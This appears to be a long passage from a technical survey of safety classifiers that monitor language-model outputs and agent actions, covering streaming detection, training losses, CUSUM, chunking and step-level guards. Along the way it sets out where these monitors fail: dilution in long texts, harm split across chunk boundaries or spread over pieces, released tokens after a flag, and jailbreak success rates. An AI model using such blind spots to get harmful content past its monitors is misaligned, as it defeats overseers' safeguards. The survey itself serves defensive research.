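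When a classifier checks a text after every token, consecutive versions differ by only one token, so its errors on them are nearly identical. Most of the added risk of stopping a harmless text comes from new material, such as a change of subject or a quotation. If a threshold stops 0.1% of harmless 500-token replies, and every further 500 tokens carry the same independent risk, it will stop about 2% of harmless 10,000-token reports.

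Detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of the harmful span and the flag. It matters because recall for whole texts doesn't measure timing. In their tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags at any point, which would include a flag on the last token of the instructions. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. A flag before the harmful span also counts as stopping the attack, although it may be a false alarm in a text that happens to become harmful later.

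The user may also see tokens that the service releases after the flag. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that seemed to defeat the paper's safeguards completely, but only because a software error let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. The harmful span in the chemistry report is only about 100 tokens long, so with that bug the user could have received all of it even if the classifier were perfect.

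In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team directly measured how long the streaming version of Qwen3Guard takes to flag unsafe content. Annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies, and the guard's first flag fell inside that sentence in about 86% of them. In 569 outputs that included the model's reasoning, which is less orderly than a finished answer, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. A delay of 128 tokens would be short enough for a long harmful essay but could be too long for the gas instructions.

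Scoring less often saves computation but delays detection. *PGuard* can score once every p tokens, because risk usually shows across phrases rather than in single tokens, but this can delay detection by up to p − 1 additional tokens. *SentGuard* (2026) scores after each sentence and reports earlier detection than token-level guards on most of its measures. Its false-alarm rate on safe streams averages 7.4%, which is far too high for a filter on ordinary traffic.

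A service can avoid showing harmful text by holding back the newest tokens. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before releasing it. The Qwen Team tested a 40-token buffer with a system called CARE, which deletes flagged text and has the model try again, up to five times. On prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, the share of safe replies from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. When a flag triggers a rewrite, a false alarm briefly delays the reply instead of cutting it off.

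### Training with a label that describes the ending

Most training texts have a single label for the whole reply, but a streaming classifier needs a score for every opening. Sharma and colleagues added an output layer to a language model so that it predicts, at each token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. Their simplest loss compares every prediction pₜ with the final label y:

L = λ·L_next + Σₜ ℓ(y, pₜ)

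Here ℓ is the logarithmic loss used earlier for pooled scores. L_next is the ordinary next-word prediction loss, kept to stabilise training, and λ is its weight.

With pₜ = σ(zₜ), where zₜ is the logit at token t and σ is the sigmoid function, every token gets its own correction and training is stable. But harmful and harmless texts often begin the same way. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, two texts share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, so the loss pushes the score to 0.5 throughout the opening. If 30% of training reports that open with the history of industrial chemistry turn harmful, the best score for that opening is 0.3. That forecast is correct for the training set, but in real traffic the fraction might be one in ten thousand.

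The per-token loss also ignores the fact that the classifier can't take back a stop. Sharma and colleagues therefore tried the cumulative maximum, which replaces each prediction with the highest one so far:

pₜ = max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

If the five tokens of a harmless text score 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the cumulative maxima are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The loss therefore counts the early peak four times and ignores the three tokens after it. This suits a filter that ends the reply after one peak. In a harmful text, though, the loss has the same fault as maximum pooling, because it corrects only the highest-scoring token so far, even if that token is harmless. Sharma and colleagues found that the cumulative maximum improved performance but that this fault could make training unstable.

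They combined the two losses by mixing the predictions:

pₜ = (1 − ω)·σ(zₜ) + ω·max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The classifier first learns roughly which tokens matter, then learns to avoid isolated peaks.

Sharma and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded on a sample of prompts from attack testing. The rate was 14% against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% after they added an input classifier, and 0.5% after they also added the streaming output classifier. That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so these figures are weak evidence of performance at a practical threshold. A later version with more training data and new thresholds blocked over 95% of attack attempts of kinds absent from its training data, and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

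### Smoothing the scores and weighting the loss

For their probe, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the blended loss with a method that has two parts. They average the logits over the last M = 16 tokens,

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

and then weight the loss at each token by how harmful the text looks there:

L = Σₜ wₜ·ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)),  wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/φ) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ/φ)

As in the softmax-weighted mean, φ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. Cunningham and colleagues use φ = 1.

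Suppose the chemistry report has 9,900 harmless tokens with a smoothed logit of −5 and 100 harmful tokens at +3. In a plain average, the harmless tokens get 99% of the weight, and most of the loss comes from correctly scoring them as harmless. With softmax weights they get about 3%, so scoring the opening as harmless adds very little to the probe's loss.

If a harmless report of the same length has 20 consecutive tokens with logits of +3 and the rest at −5, the plain average gives a loss of 0.013, while the weighted loss is 2.6, about 200 times as large. The method therefore penalises the kind of peak that would stop a harmless reply. It has less effect early in training, when all the logits are close to zero and every token has about the same weight.

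In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average like the EMA probe's, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores. If the noise in the scores is independent across tokens, giving the newest score a weight α of about 0.12 smooths as much as a 16-token window.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people who tried to break the safeguards, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weights let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding when the probe read all layers of the model. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum and the blended loss. Windows of about 16 tokens did best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse, as scan theory would predict for harmful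 passages of moderate length. All of these comparisons used a linear probe, so they don't show that the blended loss is a poor choice for a language model whose internal layers are also trained.

An earlier comparison from the same company isolates the effect of the running maximum, although it scored prompts rather than outputs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons, and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which needed 0.6% as much computation as the main model. The EMA probe, which differs from it only in how it combines token scores, did better than a classifier that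 needed 2% as much.

A third probe did about as well using the activations at the end of a question, appended to the prompt, about whether the conversation was harmful. For a streamed reply, the service would have to append the question again at every check, which removes much of the savings in compute.

### Labels for every token

Another way to handle shared openings is to label individual tokens. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts and replies with a label on each token. They took replies from an existing safety dataset, generated more with a model that had no safety training, and labelled the new ones by majority vote of three moderation services. A language model then split each reply into sentences and labelled them. Li and colleagues kept a reply only if its sentence labels agreed with its overall label.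 In harmful sentences, they marked nouns, verbs and other content words as harmful, and words such as "of" and "the" as harmless.

These token labels are sentence labels with the small words removed, and no person marked the tokens. Two other automatic methods did worse in a preliminary test. One marked tokens to which a safety-trained model assigned a much lower probability than a model without safety training did. The other marked words that a language model deleted to make the reply harmless.

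Li and colleagues used FineHarm to train the Streaming Content Monitor, which has one output that scores each token and another that scores the complete reply. The loss has a term for each, plus a consistency term:

L_logic = −log(1 − c + c·m)

where c is the score for the complete reply and m is the highest token score. If c = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the monitor is calling the reply harmful without finding a harmful token in it, and the term is 1.27. In the opposite case, with c = 0.1 and m = 0.9, it is only 0.01. The term therefore pushes the monitor to find a harmful token in every harmful reply but does little to stop false alarms on tokens. When Li and colleagues removed it from the largest monitor, recall fell from 97% to 92% and false alarms fell from 2.3% to 0.7%.

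In use, the monitor ignores its output for complete replies and stops the model once it has scored k tokens as harmful. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. The table compares monitors that use k = 4 with detectors trained on complete replies. Li and colleagues ran those detectors once on the finished reply and also on every prefix of it, stopping the reply after 5 or 10 harmful verdicts.

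| Model size | Detector on finished reply: recall / false alarms | Same detector on every opening | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 94.5% / 3.2% | 90.6% / 12.4% | 95.2% / 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 98.3% / 1.9% | 98.7% / 20.8% | 98.0% / 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 92.3% / 6.7% | 98.4% / 36.8% | 97.2% / 2.3% |

Running an ordinary detector on every opening produced four to eleven times as many false alarms. The running maximum can't be the whole cause, because the monitor also scores every opening and has few false alarms. Most of the increase must come from using a detector on partial texts, which it never saw in training. The 7-billion-parameter detector did about as well as a rule that ignores the reply and flags every answer to a harmful prompt, so the detector may have been reacting mainly to the subject. On the full dataset, that rule would have 98.8% recall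 and 37.5% false alarms.

The monitor stopped harmful replies after reading 18% of their tokens on average. This is weaker evidence of early detection for long outputs, because harmful replies in FineHarm average only 416 words and 46% of their sentences are harmful. Those sentences are spread fairly evenly, so the first 18%, about 75 words, usually contains some harmful text. Only 1% of the chemistry report is harmful, and no detector could justifiably stop it before the harmful span begins.

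Counting to k also works badly in long texts because the count never resets. Suppose the monitor wrongly scores one harmless token in 2,000 as harmful, independently of the others. About one harmless 500-token reply in 7,500 would contain at least four such tokens, compared with about 73% of harmless 10,000-token reports.

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier network that reads the last layer of the model writing the reply. Each token starts with the label of the whole text, and the labels are corrected during training. The classifier keeps an average activation pattern, called a prototype, for safe tokens and another for unsafe ones, and updates them using the tokens it classifies most confidently. Each token's label gradually moves towards the class whose prototype the token resembles more. The classifier adds 0.4 milliseconds per token on an 8-billion-parameter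 model that takes 48 milliseconds to write each one.

Correcting the token labels seems to help a little. With labels for whole texts only, average F1 was 76.7 on prompts and 80.0 on responses. Adding copied token labels lowered both slightly, and correcting those labels raised them to 78.1 and 81.7. The gain on responses is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 79.7 for what appears to be the same model. These scores use only the verdict at the last token, so they don't show how often stopping at the first token flagged as unsafe would cut off a harmless reply.

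Xuan and colleagues also had people label 2,694 tokens in 30 exchanges, and ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7 on them. But 65% of those tokens were unsafe, so a classifier that labeled every token unsafe would score 78.6.

Qwen3Guard's labels come from sampled continuations and a second model's check of the text so far. They avoid the shared-opening problem more directly, because tokens before the harmful point count as safe. On English replies, the streaming guard's average F1 was 1.9 to 2.8 points below the generative version's, depending on model size. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) leaves out the check of the text so far and trains a guard to predict how harmful the likely continuations are. Such a guard can stop a reply before any harm appears, but it will also stop some replies that would have stayed harmless.

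### Adding up weak evidence

Statisticians faced the streaming problem long before language models, for example in factories that needed to notice quickly when a machine began to produce faulty parts. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence and starts again from zero whenever the evidence runs out:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + sₜ − κ)

It raises an alarm when Wₜ reaches a threshold h. The allowance κ, a small amount subtracted at every token, keeps ordinary noise from building up. In the following run, scores average 0 on harmless tokens and 1 on harmful ones, κ is 0.5, and h is 4. The harmful span starts at token 6.

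| Token | Score | CUSUM | Moving average (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 6 (harm begins) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.19 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 4.2 (alarm) | 1.19 |

A harmless token has the highest single score, but the sum it starts is almost back to zero two tokens later. The alarm comes at the sixth harmful token, a delay of five tokens. The sum's last zero also gives an estimate of where the harm began. Here that estimate is token 3, which is three tokens too early.

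Wₜ equals the largest total of (score − κ) over all stretches that end at the current token, or zero if every total is negative. CUSUM is therefore a scan over windows of every length, and it needs only one stored number. If harmful tokens score m standard deviations higher than harmless ones and the noise is normal and independent, the best allowance is m/2. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no test can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

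log(γ) / (m²/2)

where γ is the average number of harmless tokens between false alarms, and that CUSUM achieves this limit. Halving m makes the delay about four times as long, while a much longer text adds only a little.

In the earlier example of a 64-token span in 8,192 tokens, with m = 0.75, a standard approximation gives a threshold of about 15 for 1% false alarms. CUSUM then catches roughly 90% of the spans before they end, about as many as a sliding window of exactly the right length. But the average delay is about 40 tokens, and by then the user has read well over half of the passage. At m = 3, the delay falls to about three tokens. A better token classifier shortens the delay far more than any change in the stopping rule.

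A moving average with α = 0.5 would miss nearly all of these spans at m = 0.75. It averages over only about three tokens, so its threshold has to be about 2.7, and the harmful tokens raise it to only 0.75 on average. A smaller α would help, but choosing one requires deciding how much text the average should cover.

The moving average is less prone to false alarms when a harmless subject raises the scores throughout a text. Suppose the token scores in the report on chemical weapons treaties average 0.475, which is 0.1 above the allowance in this example. The moving average stays near that level and raises no alarm, but CUSUM gains about 0.1 per token and stops the report within about 150 tokens. An operator could raise the allowance, but CUSUM would then miss harmful passages that raise the scores only slightly.

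Researchers have begun to use CUSUM with language models, but not yet for this task. *SafeDream* (2026) adds up safety risk scores over conversation turns, rather than tokens, to catch attacks that build gradually. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies the test to single tokens, but in prompts rather than outputs. It adds up the model's uncertainty about each next token to find text that an attacker has appended. Its main experiments set the allowance to zero, so the sum can drift higher in longer harmless prompts.

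The nearest match is *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the token where a model begins to state something false. It cites a finding that the first token of a false passage is much easier to detect than the rest, with an AUROC near 0.8 against 0.5 for later tokens. If harmful passages behaved the same way, later tokens would add little evidence, and taking the maximum score could work better than accumulating scores. None of these three papers runs CUSUM on a harm classifier's token scores as the classifier reads a model's output. The streaming guards described above use maxima, counts or moving averages.

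## What is lost when pieces of a text are judged apart?

The streaming guards above score each new token using all the text before it. A classifier that processes a long text in separate windows has much less context for each score, which protects it from dilution but can also remove information it needs.

A boundary can cut a span in two. If a chunk ends after the fifth digit of a phone number, neither that chunk nor the next contains the full number that a filter would look for. A sentence can also change its meaning without its surroundings. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an online comment that reads "Keep the hell out", which looks rude until you see that the previous comment asked for the title of a "hell out" movie. A text can also reveal something that none of its parts reveals. For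 example, a book review gives away the ending if it mentions early on that the murderer is left-handed and much later that the gardener is the only left-handed guest.

Overlapping windows prevent the cuts. They rarely help with changed meaning or with content that exists only in combination.

### How much overlap keeps a span whole

Suppose windows of w words start at every s-th word, and a harmful span is L words long. The last window to start at or before the span's first word starts at most s − 1 words earlier. That window contains the whole span if (s − 1) + L is no more than w, which gives the rule

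L ≤ w − s + 1

A span one word longer can fall where no window contains all of it. If it begins s − 1 words after the start of a window, that window leaves out the span's last word and the next window leaves out its first.

An 80-word window that moves 40 words at a time is guaranteed to capture a whole span only if the span is 41 words or shorter. Chunks don't overlap, so their guarantee shrinks to a single word. With 256-word chunks, one of the sizes Chen and colleagues used for Chunked Detection, a boundary would cut a randomly placed 80-word span 31% of the time.

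If the windows overlap, a cut span no longer than a window still falls mostly inside one of them. When the rule doesn't cover such a span, the window containing the most of it holds at least (w + L − s)/2 of its words. For an 80-word span and 80-word windows that overlap by half, this gives the 60 words found earlier.

The operator needs w = s + 79 to be sure of catching the whole 80-word span. The table shows how much processing this requires for the 8,000-word report.

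| Step (words) | Window (words) | Windows | Words read, relative to the report | Harmful share of the window with the span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 7,921 | 79 times | 100% |
| 40 | 119 | 199 | 3.0 times | 67% |
| 80 | 159 | 100 | 2.0 times | 50% |
| 160 | 239 | 50 | 1.5 times | 33% |
| 320 | 399 | 25 | 1.2 times | 20% |

The overlapping windows in the middle row never cut the span, and there are as many of them as there are 80-word chunks. However, the guard processes twice as much text, and the span fills only half of its window. Compared with 159-word chunks, the overlap raises the number of windows from 51 to 100. If each window had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a harmless report would rise from 5.0% to 9.5%. The real increase should be smaller because neighbouring windows share half their words.

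Overlap adds windows but doesn't make them longer. If the sentence that changes a passage's meaning is 2,000 words earlier, only a window of more than 2,000 words can include both. The same limit applies to the two clues in the book review. Overlap helps a classifier interpret a passage only when the missing context is just across a boundary, as when one chunk ends with "She replied:" and the next begins with the quotation.

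### How often the surroundings change a judgement

The best evidence on human judgement comes from online comments rather than model outputs. Xenos and colleagues took 10,000 news comments that raters had judged alone and had new raters judge them together with the previous comment. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. The yes-or-no toxicity label stayed the same for 94.7%. Some of these changes must come from using different raters, who would have disagreed a little anyway.

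*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reduced that problem by asking the same group of annotators twice, three months apart. Labels changed for 12% of tweets when the annotators could see up to five earlier ones, though in 31% of cases the context had no particular importance. The direction of the change also varied between studies. Annotators who saw the context called more comments toxic overall in *Toxicity Detection* (2020), but fewer in the larger study.

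These rates suggest that context seldom matters for comments. I expect an 80-word window from the middle of a report to lose more when judged alone because, unlike a comment, it isn't a complete message.

 

### Quotations, refusals and unfinished sentences

Language-model moderators often misjudge quoted material even when they can see the whole message. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested models on replies that repeat a harmful claim in order to reject it, such as "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Among the replies to misinformation, it mislabelled 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of the others, though apparently only about 20 replies had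 quotation marks.

Gligorić and colleagues reduced false alarms by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation with a prompt that explained the difference between using words and mentioning them, gave examples, and asked the model to reason step by step. The share of truly harmful statements caught fell by less than three percentage points. But the prompt works only if the text being judged includes the rejection. If a boundary leaves "the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy" in one window and "is inaccurate" in the next, a model judging the first window can't tell that the claim is being rejected, whatever its instructions.

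Refusals cause similar trouble, since "I can't explain how to pick that lock" contains most of the words of the request. The StreamSafe test set, built for *SentGuard*, draws on answers that include refusals of harmful requests. Three guards designed for complete responses flagged at least one opening in 45% to 59% of the set's safe answers, although their F1 on complete answers was between 92 and 95. SentGuard also reads the question and everything before each sentence, but it was trained on such openings and flagged about 5%. The detectors trained on complete FineHarm replies had the same weakness as the three guards.

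Sometimes the words that show a passage is harmless come after it. *FreoStream* describes a guard that stops a reply at the word "overdose" when the reply is about preventing one. On four sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, a small streaming guard wrongly blocked 28.4% of cases, while a guard of the same size that read the prompt and the full response wrongly blocked 17.1%. A streaming guard with 8 billion parameters wrongly blocked 11.4%, so a larger model can make up for much of the missing text.

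### When more context doesn't help

Missing context often causes errors, but supplying it doesn't reliably remove them. *Watch Your Language* (2023) examined 244 mistakes that GPT-3.5 made on comments from one Reddit forum and traced most to some kind of missing context. But *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025) found that adding information such as forum rules, article titles and users' posting histories to GPT-3.5's prompts did not significantly improve its accuracy.

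Newer models have similar problems. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments. It flagged as toxic 12% of harmless comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words, compared with 6% and 10% for a single human rater. One comment it labeled toxic was "I recommend you also read this awesome article." Because replies deeper in a thread address other people more often, the model's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Showing the model the comment being answered increased this distortion from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of replies.

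Including the previous comment also affected human and model ratings in opposite ways. It strengthened the link between toxic comments and toxic replies in the human ratings, but weakened it in the ratings from all seven language models. This suggests that the models rate a toxic reply as milder when the input includes the toxic comment before it. If the same thing happens inside a long output, a guard could rate a harmful passage as milder when its input includes the harmful page before it.

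The Wikipedia documents that She and colleagues added also misled guards that judged user queries. Verdicts on harmful queries changed in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of those changes were from correctly flagging the query to missing it. Asking the guards to reason harder, or telling them about the added context, helped only marginally.

Context can lower false alarms by making a guard flag less overall. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a guard for robots wrongly flagged 26.8% of safe tasks when given only the text of the robot's plan, and 18.1% when also given the camera image. The paper attributes the drop to dilution of the safety signal, which also lets more attacks through. An operator who adds context therefore needs to measure recall as well as false alarms.

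### Harm that exists only in combination

A photograph of a protest is harmless with an accurate caption, but it can become disinformation if it is captioned as a different event. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) uses this example to explain why moderation systems that check images alone miss some harmful posts. Harmless pieces of a long text can also be harmful together, either by accident or because someone deliberately spread the harm across them. The same can happen when an agent acts over many steps.

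Taking the maximum of separate segment scores can't catch a report that is dangerous only because it contains both the ingredients and the reaction conditions. At least one score has to depend on both pieces.

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues tested a new exchange classifier that first checks the prompt, then reads each batch of new tokens together with the prompt and the reply so far. It needed no special training, because an ordinary input classifier worked well in this role.

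Testers then tried to break both systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Relative compute | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
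| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate and refused less ordinary traffic, so it didn't gain its advantage by flagging more. But the two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read replies, which explains its extra compute and may explain some of its success.

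The counts are also small. If the two systems had the same true rate and vulnerabilities arose independently, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. A later two-stage system, also built from exchange classifiers, had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier. That makes the improvement more believable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reading the prompt and reply together.

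### A score taken before the answer appears

Checking an answer against a document is a harmless version of the same problem. The document may be accurate and the answer may sound reasonable, so the error appears only when someone compares them. Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on this task with inputs that contained a passage, a question, and the answer to check, in that order.

The guard's activation scores were almost perfect on inputs of up to 256 tokens, with an AUROC above 0.99 for both models tested. The average AUROC was only 0.556 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, and it rose to 0.607 when Ronchetti replaced the short reference examples with longer ones. Pooling scores from several positions, which had helped a lot with harmful content, then lowered the average to 0.562. The confidence intervals overlap, so the drop is uncertain, but pooling clearly brought no similar gain here.

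The likely reason is that the answer comes last, so nearly all of the added scores came from positions where the guard had not yet processed it. If only the final position follows the answer, at least half of the pooled score comes from positions with no information about whether the answer is right.

Ronchetti also tried giving every segment the missing context. A separate text-embedding model processed the passage in overlapping chunks, each with the question and answer attached. Its AUROC was near 0.5, both on these passages and on short inputs that needed no chunking. Because the embedding model could not do the task even without chunking, this result is only weak evidence about whether attaching the question and answer would help a more capable classifier.

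### Ways to give a segment its context

The table compares the main options for the 8,000-word report, leaving out the guard's instructions and the user's prompt. The summary in the third row is 200 words, and the guard would also have to read the report once to write it.

| Method | Text available to each score | Words read |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 80-word chunks | The chunk | 8,000 |
| 159-word windows, moved 80 words at a time | The window | About 16,000 |
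| Summary placed before each 80-word chunk | The chunk and the summary | 36,000 |
| Whole text so far, resubmitted after every 80 words | Everything up to that point | 404,000 |
| Token scores from a single reading | Everything up to that token | 8,000 |

With a summary, the guard can recognize that a passage comes from a novel or a safety manual, even when the evidence is far away in the text. But adding a summary brings back some dilution, because the harmful span would fill only 29% of a 280-word input. Placing a 30-word question before each chunk instead would keep the share at 73%. A summary can also leave out the one sentence that matters, such as the early clue in the book review. And if it repeats a false claim that the whole text is fiction, that claim can affect the verdict on every chunk rather than only the one where it appears.

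Token scores from a single reading give the most context for the least computation, because the model keeps its earlier activations instead of processing the text again. They can also catch harm that exists only when pieces are combined, since the scores on the second piece can reflect the first and raise the maximum. This depends on how well the model retains a detail from thousands of words earlier, and attention may weaken over that distance. A token's score can't reflect a warning or rejection that comes later in the text.

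For finished text, an operator can add a second check that rereads each flagged passage along with the text around it. FreoStream does something similar during generation. When its streaming guard flags a token, a second component predicts roughly how the reply will continue, evaluates the whole reply, and can overrule the flag. This cut wrongful blocking from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the attack success rate rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. Part of that gain must come from requiring two unsafe verdicts instead of one. Such a check can clear a harmless quotation, but it never examines harm spread across pieces that the first classifier passed.

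## Should agent transcripts be scored step by step or as a whole?

An agent can delete files, send money or publish private data, so even an accurate guard may be too late if it only checks the finished record. To prevent harm, a guard has to judge each proposed action before it runs, and it usually needs the earlier steps as context. However, judging every step interrupts many harmless tasks. The finished record is better suited to audits because it also shows what happened after each action. Developers built guards of both kinds in 2026, but their experiments rarely separate the effect of the unit scored from the effects of other differences between the guards.

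### One harmful action in 40 steps

Suppose a user asks an office agent to write a sales report and share it with a client. The agent takes 40 steps. In the first 23 it searches folders, reads sales figures and draws charts. At step 24 it copies a spreadsheet of staff salaries into the report folder by mistake, but it doesn't expose the salaries until step 31, when it creates a public link to the folder. It spends the last nine steps tidying the charts and writing a summary.

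| What the guard reads | What it can know about step 31 | Can it prevent the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| The step alone | The agent wants to share the report folder, as the user asked | Only by objecting to public links in general |
| The step and everything before it | The folder has contained a salary file since step 24 | Yes |
| The finished trajectory | The same, plus anything that happened after step 31 | No |

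A prefix is the part of a trajectory up to and including the proposed action. If every step is 200 words long, the whole trajectory is as long as the chemistry report. Step 31 then makes up 2.5% of the trajectory and 3.2% of the prefix that ends with it, so that step is diluted nearly as much for a guard that reads prefixes as for one that reads the whole trajectory.

Rereading the prefix at every step means reading about 20 times the length of a 40-step trajectory and 200 times the length of a 400-step one.

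### The case for labelling complete executions

Feng, Du and colleagues argue in *BraveGuard* (June 2026) that an action's safety can depend on which files the agent opened earlier and what it sends over the network later, so they label each execution as a whole. To get training data, they collected 110 papers on threats to agents, turned the threats into 7,308 tasks of two to five sub-steps, and had an agent called OpenClaw carry out tasks on a computer. Each resulting trajectory got one label, safe or unsafe, with a short rationale. They then trained two versions of Qwen3Guard and one of Llama Guard on these labels.

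The main test used trajectories from AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful computer tasks. With GPT-5.5 running the agent, seven existing guards averaged 38.8% accuracy and caught 20% of the unsafe trajectories. On average, the three trained guards had 82.4% accuracy and caught 91% of the unsafe trajectories.

That is a large gain in recall, but the false-alarm rate is high. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 195 unsafe and 68 safe trajectories, and imply that the trained guards flagged between 38% and 47% of the safe ones. A guard that flagged every trajectory would have had 74% accuracy. Feng and colleagues also didn't train a guard on step labels from the same executions, so the gain supports training on agent records but doesn't show that labelling them whole is better.

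Their argument also supports two different conclusions. If an action's safety depends on earlier file access, the guard needs the history, which a prefix provides. Only dependence on later events favours scoring the finished record, and even then the guard can often wait for those events, unless the ambiguous action is irreversible. For example, an agent that packs the salary files into an archive may be making a backup. If it later tries to upload the archive to a stranger's server, the guard can stop the upload.

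### Judging each action before it runs

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard that accepts either a finished trajectory or a prefix with a proposed action. Their data generator writes a trajectory with a designated first unsafe action, then keeps the steps before that action and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safe way to continue. A separate harmless trajectory uses the same tools. The guard therefore can't succeed just by recognising a suspicious opening or a dangerous tool.

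StepGuard averaged 83.0% accuracy on three benchmarks of complete trajectories and 84.8% on two benchmarks of single actions with their context. GPT-5.4 averaged 83.0% and 81.3% on the same two groups of benchmarks. When Zheng and colleagues used StepGuard to protect a working agent on two benchmarks of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads), attacks succeeded 77% less often than without a guard. The agent's success rate on its real tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points.

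*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids rereading the earlier steps. A frozen language model turns each instruction, observation and action into a list of numbers, and a small recurrent network keeps a running summary of the trajectory. The network uses that summary to predict the state after the proposed action and to estimate both the risk that the action is hazardous now and the risk that the trajectory is heading towards a hazard. A decision takes about 25 milliseconds on average.

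Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. They set the threshold from the highest score in each safe trajectory, which is the whole-text calibration recommended earlier for long outputs. On SafetyDrift's test set, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe trajectories with a 3.7% false-alarm rate. Those percentages are consistent with one miss and one false alarm in just 27 trajectories of each kind. With the same threshold on three other benchmarks, DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of unsafe trajectories, with false-alarm rates of 10% to 29%.

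In a live test on 100 tasks, DreamGuard kept the agent safe in 73% of the unsafe cases, compared with 67% for the best rival, a difference of only three cases. Both preserved 90% of the harmless cases.

In *STEPSAFE* (October 2026), Gu, Gao and colleagues train a guard to decide whether to let an action proceed, ask for clarification or stop it. For reinforcement learning, they used 3,184 trajectories with 22,000 labelled steps. These included 512 unsafe trajectories written for the purpose, each paired with a safe version that is identical until the violation.

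The tests covered 4,033 trajectories from five benchmarks. Gu and colleagues ran every guard on each step in turn and counted a trajectory as flagged if the guard intervened at any step. In the table, a miss means the guard did not intervene in time to prevent the harm.

| Guard | Main training material | Unsafe trajectories missed | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | Finished trajectories | 8.2% | 58.7% |
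| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Chat text | 75.6% | 51.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Chat text | 47.0% | 19.1% |
| StepGuard, 4B | Trajectories and proposed actions | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| StepSafe, 4B | Proposed actions | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, 8B | Proposed actions | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose model | 18.0% | 17.5% |
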